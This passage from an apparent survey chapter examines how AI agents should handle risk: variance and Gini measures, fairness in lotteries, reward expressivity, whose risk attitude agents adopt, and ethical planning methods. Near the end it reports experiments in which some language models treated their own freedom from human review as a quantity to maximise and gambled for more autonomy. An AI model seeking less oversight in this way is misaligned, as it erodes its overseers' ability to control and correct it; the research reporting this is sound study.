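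Hansson proposes starting from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asking when something overrides it. A greater benefit to someone else isn't enough, because that would allow people to exploit one another. Requiring each risk to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would stop all traffic. But people can exchange risks, as drivers do when each accepts the danger from the others. Hansson concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The equity requirement rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

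Under this rule, it matters, for example, whether the pedestrian also orders deliveries or drives past other people's homes. The robot's return doesn't include this information. A program couldn't apply the rule yet anyway, because Hansson leaves open what an equitable system is.

### One death for certain, or two at even odds

These measures can miss moral differences, and variance can also conflict with moral views that many people hold. Suppose the return is minus the number of deaths among two people, Ann and Bob. The expected number of deaths is one for every option in the table.

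| Option | Possible deaths | Variance | Ann's risk | Bob's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| One of them dies, chosen by lot | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| A separate coin toss for each | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| One coin toss for both | 0 or 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

An agent that penalises variance ranks the top two rows equal best. People who especially dread losing everyone at once would agree that the last row is the worst. But others might prefer it because Ann and Bob share the same fate, and many would object to the first row because Ann has no chance. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* examines six principles of fairness for such a two-person society and determines which of them can be satisfied together.

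The preference for low variance becomes more disturbing when the agent can shift risk from one person to another. Suppose Ann dies with probability p and Bob, independently, with probability 1 − p. The expected number of deaths is always 1. The chance that both die is p(1 − p), which is also the chance that neither does, so the variance is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when they share the risk equally, 0.18 when Ann's risk is 90%, and 0 when her death is certain. An agent that minimises variance will therefore put the whole risk on one person.

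Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved a general result of this kind, and the two-person case shows why it holds. If u(n) is the utility of n deaths, the expected utility is

u(1) + p(1 − p) × [u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1)]

Equal risks make p(1 − p) as large as possible, so they are best only if the bracket is positive. This means that an even chance of no deaths or two is better than one certain death. Any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks must be risk-seeking in this sense, which conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. The expected number of deaths is the same for every p, so minimising it does not favour equal risks either. Keeney was writing about projects such as power plants. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* notes that a small group often bears the risk of such projects while a different group gets the benefit.

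Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between the certain loss of one life, not yet identified, among N people and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. Most people's answers showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain loss, as a penalty on variance does.

But everyone's risk is 1/N in both options, so the answers do not show that people are indifferent to who bears a risk. Someone could consistently want both equal risks and no catastrophes, and choose the lot in the table. A utility function over the number of deaths cannot express this view, because the lot and Ann's certain death both produce one death. The conflict Keeney found therefore comes partly from counting only deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a later paper by Keeney and Robert Winkler, separates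 the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the resulting deaths, and includes both in the utility model alongside the number of deaths.

### Fairness before and after the draw

Diamond's two-page comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), made the case for drawing lots well known. It challenged a theorem of Harsanyi's, which says that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a donated kidney, and giving it to either is equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

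Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replaced the axiom responsible for this with weaker ones that favour such tosses. One formula the weaker axioms allow for two people multiplies their expected utilities. If having the kidney is worth 2 and going without is worth 1, giving it to Ann scores 2 × 1 = 2, and the coin toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

For two people, this product equals the square of their average expected utility, minus the variance between them. This is a mean-variance formula with variance measured across people rather than across runs. A statistic of spread can therefore represent a concern for fairness, provided the agent tracks each person's utility separately. However, the product also misses some distinctions, because it would give the last three rows of the table above the same score.

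Harsanyi objected that if a toss is fairer than giving Ann the kidney, it is still fairer after she has won the toss, so the planner should toss again, and so on forever. The robot with a cap on variance had the same time inconsistency. Epstein and Segal reply that a planner should remember the chances people have already had. In their example, Ann and Bob toss a coin for good health, worth 10, and there are two units of money to divide between them. One unit is worth 2 to a person, and both are worth 3. Before the toss, dividing the money equally gives each an expected utility of 7, for a score of 49. Promising both units to the loser would give each 6.5, for a score of 42.25.

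Once Ann has won, however, a planner that keeps no record of earlier chances breaks the agreement, because giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30 and equal shares score 12 × 2 = 24. A planner that takes Bob's earlier chance into account gives him less weight now and keeps to the plan. To be fair in this way, an agent has to record what might have happened to each person, which is much more than the running total of rewards that a mean-variance agent needs.

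Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth, which already distributes talents and illnesses at random. Epstein and Segal agree that this natural lottery can count, and they call for a second one only when the claims are still equally strong after it.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) show in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that if a planner applies a risk measure to each person's prospects and adds up the scores, a lottery can rank below giving the good to one person. In their example, each patient squares the probability of getting the kidney, which is the same as scoring prospects by J minus the Gini deviation. If the kidney is worth 1, half a chance of it is worth only 0.25. A coin toss between the two patients then scores 0.5 in total, while giving the kidney to one of them scores 1. If the patients dislike risk, the lottery looks harmful to both.

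Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat a chance as a good in its own right, with diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a certain one. This would explain people's well-documented preference for bets with known odds, which they cite as evidence. It also has an awkward consequence: if Ann gains more than Bob from having a chance, a planner that maximises total good may have to give her better odds in the lottery. They accept this in principle, but think planners will seldom know enough to act on it.

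### Can the reward carry the moral difference?

The designer chose the reward of −30, and can change it to −3,000 for hitting a pedestrian if that is worse than breaking the robot. The two versions of route B then no longer have the same distribution of returns. On this view, moral judgement belongs in the reward, and the measure of risk only has to account for chance.

A law-invariant risk measure depends only on the distribution of returns, but the designer can still choose a better reward to generate those returns. The agent's state can include whether the victim is the owner or a stranger and whether anyone gave a warning, so the reward can depend on these facts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, some reward makes that rule optimal. A suitable reward therefore exists if the designer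 knows what the robot should do in every situation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. It also proves that for some tasks no such reward exists.

Rights are harder to express because everything in a single reward can be traded. With a penalty of 3,000, an agent that maximises J avoids route B while a good trip pays 20, but takes it once a good trip pays more than about 344. A larger penalty only raises the price. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum, a result closely related to Harsanyi's theorem. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes three rules that a designer might well want:

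- minimise injuries first, and consider profit only to break ties
- make the worst-off group as well off as possible
- maximise profit, provided that expected safety reaches a set level

Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. They justify this standard by arguing that learning in complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

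Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning turns an agent into a hedonistic act utilitarian. That seems too strong, because the delivery robot maximises its owner's reward, not everyone's happiness, and a designer can penalise an action for any reason. But Roff also suggests placing constraints on actions, which addresses the problem of trade-offs. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, likewise keep forbidden states separate from negative utilities. Their program is based on a method of Hansson's for judging a choice from the viewpoint of its possible outcomes.

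Constraints do not remove the difficulty with small probabilities. Every trip has some chance of injuring someone, so a robot that put avoiding injury strictly first would never leave the depot. A cap on the probability of injury lets the robot operate, but the designer then has to justify the level of the cap and decide whether it applies to each person or to the whole city, which are the same problems Smith raises for thresholds.

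Statistics of the agent's return also leave out the value of giving people a fair chance. Suppose the agent gets one reward for giving Ann the kidney and another for giving it to Bob. If it randomises, its expected reward is a weighted average of the two, so whatever the rewards are, a draw can never be better than both of the direct choices. Penalising the variance or the Gini deviation does not change this. A cap on variance can make randomising worthwhile, as it did for the robot's routes, but for reasons unrelated to fairness.

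The designer could make tossing a coin a separate action and reward it. The philosopher John Broome has defended a similar move, in which "Ann gets the kidney by a fair procedure" counts as a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney". Bradley and Stefánsson think this is partly right, but they note that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether that is possible without contradiction. A bonus for tossing a coin would also go to an agent whose coin lands heads 99% of the time, unless the reward depends on the odds. If it does, the reward has to account for chance, which the risk measure was supposed to do.

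The same thing happens when the robot speeds past an unwarned pedestrian and just misses her. The encyclopedia entry argues that even if outcomes include intentions and violated rights, they still leave out the taking of the risk, because that is not a property of any one outcome. Reinforcement learning can partly address this, because a reward can depend on the action, so the designer can penalise speeding even when nobody gets hurt. But a sensible penalty would depend on how likely an injury was, and perhaps also on what else the robot could have done, such as sounding a warning. Skalse and Abate call tasks "modal" if they depend on what the agent could have done, and show that an ordinary reward typically cannot express them.

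The state can record whether a pedestrian consented to the risk, and that may be enough for a trial with volunteers. But people consent to a risk of a certain size, and someone who accepts a one in 10,000 chance of injury has not accepted a one in ten chance. The actual chance depends on the robot's whole policy, which changes as it learns, while an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. To respect each person's consent, the designer would have to estimate the risk to that person separately and keep it below the level they accepted. Passers-by who never had the chance to consent would still need some other protection.

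## Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

Every method described so far requires someone to choose a number. The delivery robot switches from route B to route A when the weight λ on variance rises above 1/45, when the CVaR level α drops below a half, or when the β of its exponential utility rises above about 0.03. The mathematics does not determine what these values should be, and the robot's owner, its manufacturer and the people on the pavement might all choose differently.

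In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls a large part of this difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that cannot itself be morally responsible acts on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear which one. It could stand in for its user, for whoever would have made the decision before the agent existed, or for a designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of copies behave.

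### One rescue or a hundred

In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. An agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the second, where that number is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

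Diminishing marginal utility is a poor explanation for their caution, because the third life saved matters as much as the first. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows people to be cautious even when every unit of a good has the same value to them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate it with a coin toss that loses 100 or wins 200:

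1. Start from the worst outcome. The agent is certain to get at least −100.
2. Add the possible improvement. The agent has a 0.5 chance of getting 300 more, so the ordinary expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50.
3. Apply a risk function to that probability. Buchak's standard example squares it, which gives −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent declines the bet.

If there are more than two outcomes, the agent weights each further improvement by the squared probability of doing at least that well. Exponents above 1 make an agent risk-averse and exponents below 1 make it risk-seeking. (The appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues has these the wrong way round.)

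Squaring gives the same score as J minus the Gini deviation, so route B scores 10.5 and the robot narrowly prefers it to route A. The second accident scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the same agent would send the team to the first accident.

Now suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, all independent and all decided the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%. Always choosing the first now looks unreasonable, and Buchak's theory also favors the second. With squared probabilities, always choosing the second scores about 141, compared with 100 for always choosing the first.

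The cautious rescuer and the bold designer can therefore have the same attitude to risk and differ only in how many decisions they treat as a single choice. An agent that applied the squared weighting to each accident separately would still choose the first option every time, much as the robot with step-by-step CVaR never took route B.

The effect is even stronger for a fleet of robots. Over 10,000 independent trips, route B has a mean total of 150,000 and a standard deviation of 15 × √10,000 = 1,500, while route A returns 100,000. Route B's total would have to be 33 standard deviations below its mean to fall below route A's. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for someone who controls this many decisions should be risk-neutral in each one. The usual practice of maximising an expected score already makes the agent risk-neutral, although designers rarely defend it this way.

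The same reasoning can apply to a single user whose agent makes many decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept 100 of them. The chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%. If agents let people make far more of these decisions, even cautious people may have reason to behave more like risk-neutral ones.

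### Copies that fail together

Thoma's calculations assume that the cases are independent. The outcomes for copies of one program often won't be, because the copies share maps, updates and bugs. If all 10,000 trips on route B succeed or fail together, the mean is still 150,000, but the standard deviation is also 150,000, and there is a one in ten chance of losing 300,000. The manufacturer then faces the same gamble as the owner of one robot, with stakes 10,000 times as high, and has as much reason for caution.

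Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of trips raises the standard deviation to about 15,000, ten times the figure for independent trips. If the failure rate is unknown and could be either 0 or 0.2, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is about 50,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the sudden crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a real example of systems going wrong together.

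The case for risk neutrality therefore applies only to luck that differs from one copy to the next. A manufacturer could reasonably let each robot ignore the variance from ordinary mishaps and still limit how much the whole fleet can lose at once.

### The people exposed to the risk

Suppose that every bad trip on route B injures a pedestrian, so the robot has a 10% chance of hurting someone on each trip. Over 10,000 independent trips, it injures about 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of 30. The averaging that makes the manufacturer's income predictable also makes the number of injuries predictable, but the roughly 9,000 good trips don't benefit the people who were hurt. Thoma sets aside the question of how risks are distributed, so her argument for risk neutrality concerns only the total.

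Whether the people exposed to the risk have a complaint depends partly on who they are. In the rescue example, each choice involves one person the team could save at the first accident and three it might save at the second. Always going to the first accident saves one of the four, while the bold policy of always going to the second saves 1.5 on average. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, the bold policy raises each person's chance of survival from 25% to 37.5%, and nobody has a reason to object in advance.

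But if the first accident always happens in the same remote valley, the bold policy never rescues the people who live there. The expected number of lives saved is the same in both versions. Hansson's condition, that a system of risk-taking must work to the advantage of each person exposed, seems to be met only when people share the risk of being in the first accident. A pedestrian who lives beside route B and never orders a delivery is in much the same position as the valley's residents.

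### What each answer costs

Thoma leaves the choice between the two perspectives open. In a short 2021 article, Thoma suggested that the right answer may vary with context, and in the later chapter Thoma sets out the drawbacks of each.

One reason to give the agent its user's attitude to risk is that people reasonably disagree about risk, so perhaps a company or government should not impose one attitude on everyone. Designers could offer adjustable risk settings. Users may also be held responsible for what the agent does, or feel responsible for it, and it seems unfair to blame them for a choice they would never have endorsed.

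An agent that adopts its user's attitude to risk can produce worse results across many cases. Thoma imagines a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A user who especially dreads causing two deaths might want the car to stay in its lane. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would lead to about 300 deaths instead of 200, and regulators who accepted the user's perspective would have to allow this.

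The designer's perspective avoids this problem, and the designer does decide thousands of cases at once. It also fits better with holding companies responsible. Whether a particular user's car ever gets into such a situation is largely luck, so blaming only the unlucky users would be unfair. But the cars would sometimes act against their users' considered judgement, and companies or governments would control decisions that many individuals used to make.

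Thoma argues that sharing responsibility between users and designers does not resolve the conflict. Anyone who must answer for a decision can fairly ask that it be framed from their own position, and users' and designers' positions call for different designs. A 2018 crash discussed by Clatterbuck and colleagues shows how poorly responsibility can match control. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after the company had disabled an automatic braking system. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators found that the probable cause was the driver being distracted by a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

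### Matching agents to their users

In a report written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two kinds of agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer fixes each tool's attitude and users choose from a menu of such tools, much as savers choose between cautious and aggressive pension funds.

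Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the menu, partly because attitudes to risk are hard to measure. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but even which of two people comes out as more cautious can depend on the version of the test. Clatterbuck and colleagues find it more reliable to ask people how willing they are to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10, and would use the answer to put each user in a broad class. A travel agent might get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before.

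The agent could then adjust to the user's behaviour and feedback, but only when making travel decisions, because someone who is careless about flights may still be careful with savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues also want developers to publish track records, such as the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent waiting.

When the developer does not know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if the seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but does not need permission to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain can harm people too, as when an overcautious adviser leaves a client with a small pension. Giving losses more weight than missed gains already assumes some aversion to risk.

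They also argue that developers should refuse to copy some users' attitudes to risk. Their examples include a financial agent that puts all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, and a self-driving car that goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. In one version of the car example, the user is very averse to the risk of being late. Speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time, so a car that acted on this user's risk aversion would endanger everyone else. Making the car more cautious about the user's own outcomes would increase that danger.

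Clatterbuck and colleagues offer no general rule for where recklessness begins. Their proposal leaves that judgement largely to developers, who have their own legal and commercial interests, as the Uber case showed. A menu of agents lets the user make an informed choice, but a pedestrian has no say in which agent the user picks.

### Agents with little left to lose

An agent's attitude to risk can also differ from its owner's without anyone having chosen that. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that simply maximise their expected total reward but have a limited budget. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends if it reaches zero. They call this a survival bandit, after the "bandit" problems in which a gambler chooses between slot machines.

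In one example, an AI assistant has built up 10 units of a person's goodwill and has one reply left. If the goodwill runs out, the person ends the conversation, so the assistant never counts a loss of more than 10 units.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Actual mean | Mean as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10, or −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
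| Very detailed answer | 10, or −100 with probability 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one would be better for the person on average. When it has little goodwill and many replies left, it becomes too cautious instead and keeps asking for more detail, because it would lose all its future rewards if the conversation ended. It reliably picks the reply that is best on average only when it has plenty of goodwill.

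Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 10,000 has no effect because the agent still counts a loss of only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for a neutral reaction, which the very detailed answer never produces. A simpler remedy, if the designer can do it, is to make the agent bear the full loss even after the run has ended. The agent would then have no reason to gamble, but it would still have a reason to keep the conversation going.

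They also tried a small game on five language models. The player starts with $1 and in each round picks a silver coin, which pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 at even odds. With three rounds to play, all three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) began with the gold coin. The best strategy that begins this way leaves the player with about $6.88 on average if debts don't count. With the same strategy, an owner who had to pay the debts would average $1.25, compared with $4 from choosing silver every time.

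With ten rounds, all five models chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also did not make clear whether the player would owe the debt.

### What language models choose

Larger studies also suggest that language models are more cautious when they answer without calculating. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, though how much varied between companies. But each model had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, so it had no room to reason. Reordering the options or adding a clearly worse one could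 also change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

Mikaelson and colleagues let most new models reason before answering, and they attribute these models' near-neutrality toward risk to calculation. In their tests of older OpenAI models, answers given without reasoning were more cautious. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also fits their explanation. Five models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the certain amount and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, calculation favoured neither option, and most models preferred the certain amount.

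Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the winnings. The table shows the guaranteed number of tokens (a made-up currency) that a model treated as equal to a 50-50 gamble averaging 10 tokens. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the guaranteed amounts went up in steps of one.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
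| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no clear distinction. In Thoma's terms, the first group behaves a little more like a stand-in for an individual user. Their extra caution reflects a general assumption about people, though, since the prompt did not describe any particular person's attitude to risk.

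The models' choices differed further when the situations were more realistic. When asked to invest teachers' pension savings, Claude Opus 5 often chose the safer fund despite its lower average return. In one answer it objected that the teachers had never agreed to the gamble and would have to live with the result, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. No statistic of the fund's return includes either consideration.

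In another question, the model chose between a guaranteed share of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble on a much larger share. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14% over a gamble averaging 45%, and wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, offered a guaranteed 34%, calculated the average and took the gamble. They treated their own freedom from oversight as a quantity to maximise, which could worry a developer more than their risk neutrality about money.

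Sensitivity to context makes a model harder to predict. Opus 5's score changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the certain amounts together or one at a time, while the scores of three other leading models did not change. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gives more reason to expect stability, at least for some of the six models it compared on navigation, medical triage and investment.

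All of these tests measure what models choose when asked a question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared such judgements with behaviour in 156 scenarios where an agent might send an email, edit a file or buy something. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. The models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so a user who wants a careful agent would do better to state the limits than to rely on how cautious the model sounds.

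## How have designers built moral considerations about risk into decisions?

Anyone who sets limits for an agent has to decide whose risk the limits cover and what may override them. Engineers of self-driving cars and researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, have developed procedures for this. These use facts that no statistic of the agent's return contains, such as who bears a risk or which rule an action breaks. Most of the procedures still deal with chance by taking a plain average.

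### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson also proposed hypothetical retrospection, a method for making moral decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome of each option, and asks whether the choice would still seem right given what they knew beforehand. In one of Hansson's examples, someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend their choice, because an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. For the same reason, they could not defend having taken the apple, so tossing the coin is the better choice.

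Kolker and colleagues built a program around this idea in 2023. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended it from single actions to whole policies. For every possible outcome of every option, the program constructs an argument that the option was acceptable even though it led to this outcome. It then compares the outcome with each outcome of the other options. For every moral theory that the designer has included, it asks two "critical questions":

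1. Did this outcome violate the theory when the other outcome did not?
2. Was this option more likely to violate the theory than the other option?

An outcome's argument fails if another option could have avoided the violation and the decision-maker could have foreseen this. For utilitarianism, this means that the other outcome has a higher utility and the other option has a higher expected utility. The non-acceptability of an option is the total probability of its outcomes whose arguments fail, with each outcome's probability counted once for each theory that defeats its argument. The program picks the option with the lowest non-acceptability.

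The 2025 paper applies this to an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and new supplies will not arrive for two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal does not have permission to enter her house and take it. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utilities are

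stealing: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

waiting both hours: (1 − 0.4²) × (−10) = 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

Maximising expected utility therefore means stealing. (Waiting an hour, and stealing only if he is still alive, comes to −8 and does not change any of the results below.)

If utilitarianism is the only theory, hypothetical retrospection gives the same answer. When Hal waits and dies, the argument for waiting fails, because stealing had the higher expected utility and both might have lived if he had stolen. The non-acceptability of waiting is therefore 0.84. When Hal steals and someone dies, he can still defend stealing because waiting had the lower expected utility, so the non-acceptability of stealing is 0.

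The two methods always agree in this case. The option with the highest expected utility never fails the second question, and every option with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that fails both. A delivery robot that evaluated only its own return this way would take route B, and the choice would be defensible after every bad trip. The method is therefore no more risk-averse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

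The method adds something only when the designer includes a second moral theory. Suppose there is also a rule against stealing, ranked equally with utilitarianism. Stealing now breaks the rule whatever the outcome, and waiting does not, so the non-acceptability of stealing rises from 0 to 1. Waiting stays at 0.84, so Hal should wait. (The formula in the 2025 paper counts every opposing argument separately, which gives stealing a score of 3, although the text describes the score as a probability.) If the designer instead ranks one theory above the other, Hal steals when utilitarianism ranks higher and waits when the rule does.

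The designer never has to decide how many units of utility to subtract for a theft. But the comparison depends only on how likely an objection is, not on how serious it is. Suppose stealing were certain to save Hal and leave Carla unharmed. Stealing would still have a non-acceptability of 1 and waiting 0.84, so by this comparison Hal should accept an 84% chance of death to avoid a theft that hurts nobody, which few people would agree with.

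### When the rule counts for less

Kolker and colleagues also tested a longer version of the story. The insulin arrives after 200 minutes, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without it. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare are now separate considerations in the moral theories.

| What counts | Plan | Non-acceptability |
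|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | wait | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a rule against stealing | steal | 0.237 |

In this version, Hal steals even when the rule has equal rank, probably because he usually dies before he can steal anything. If he has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, the probability of a theft is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, which is exactly how much the rule adds to the non-acceptability. Waiting is almost certain to kill him. When the rule allows stealing with compensation, Hal leaves as much money as he can.

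The 2025 version also allows for goals that are not moral, such as an owner's profit. The designer sets a budget, and the planner considers only policies whose expected cost is within it. It picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability and breaks ties by choosing the lowest expected cost. The budget stops an investment program from giving money to charity until the firm is bankrupt. However, it limits only the average cost, so a policy can far exceed the budget in some runs.

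Two other choices limit what the method can represent. The planner evaluates choices in hindsight only from the end of each run, while Hansson also wanted to consider the moments in between. It also excludes policies that randomise, such as tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets the kidney, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

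The planner needed less than a tenth of a second for the insulin problem, which has 286 combinations of state and time. But the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the length of the problem, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### How likely may a broken duty be?

A familiar problem with a duty not to injure anyone is how to treat small probabilities of injury. A ban on all risk would keep the robot in its depot, and any threshold is hard to justify. Kolker and colleagues also point out in the 2023 paper that allowing more risk when the benefit is greater could turn the duty into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which its supporters wanted to avoid.

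The second critical question compares probabilities instead of using a threshold. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system knows from other students' records which book would help. The student has a 54% chance of passing if the system recommends the book and a 30% chance otherwise. There is a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the system used their data.

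If a pass adds 1 to utility and being found out subtracts 1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.49, and the system recommends it. If being found out subtracts 5, the expected utility falls to 0.29, and the system makes no recommendation. The decision therefore depends on a number that is hard to justify. With a rule against misusing personal data, the system makes no recommendation even if being found out subtracts nothing, because recommending the book is certain to break the rule.

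The comparison works less well when a violation is only possible. Suppose every bad trip on route B injures a pedestrian, and the designer ranks a rule against injuring people equally with the owner's profit. Route B has a non-acceptability of 0.1. Route A has a non-acceptability of 1, because route B has the higher expected return and a good trip on it would have earned more. The robot takes route B, and would even if its expected return were only a cent higher. If the rule ranks above profit, the robot takes route A, but it would also take route A if the chance of injury on route B were one in a billion. A designer who wants something between these extremes still needs a threshold.

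### Sharing out risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a threshold with a separate risk calculation for every road user. Their planner for self-driving cars generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it calculates

risk to a person = probability of a collision × harm to that person

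The probability comes from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on how often similar crashes in American records caused serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. If a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner uses a separate injury curve for people who have no vehicle to protect them, and it ignores property damage. It can therefore distinguish an injured pedestrian from a repair bill, which a statistic of the owner's return cannot do if both lower the return by the same amount.

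The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest total cost, which includes travel time and comfort as well as risk. The risk part combines four principles:

- **Overall risk:** the average risk across all road users.
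- **Equality:** the average gap between the risks of two road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who helped to cause it, for example by breaking traffic rules.

(The printed formula has two slips. It subtracts the overall risk from itself where the text describes subtracting the responsibility discount. It also averages the overall risk over road users but not the discount. A designer has to average both, or the planner could gain by endangering someone who broke a rule.)

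The equality term is closely related to the Gini deviation, but it compares people instead of runs. It has the same weakness at high weights. Suppose a path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.02 and the car's passenger to none. The average is 0.01 and the gap is 0.02, so with equal weights the total is 0.03. If the passenger's risk rises to 0.02 as well, the average is 0.02 and the gap is 0, so the total falls to 0.02. The planner would score this as an improvement, although the passenger is worse off and the cyclist is no safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. The problem disappears if the weight on equality is at most half the weight on overall risk, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations.

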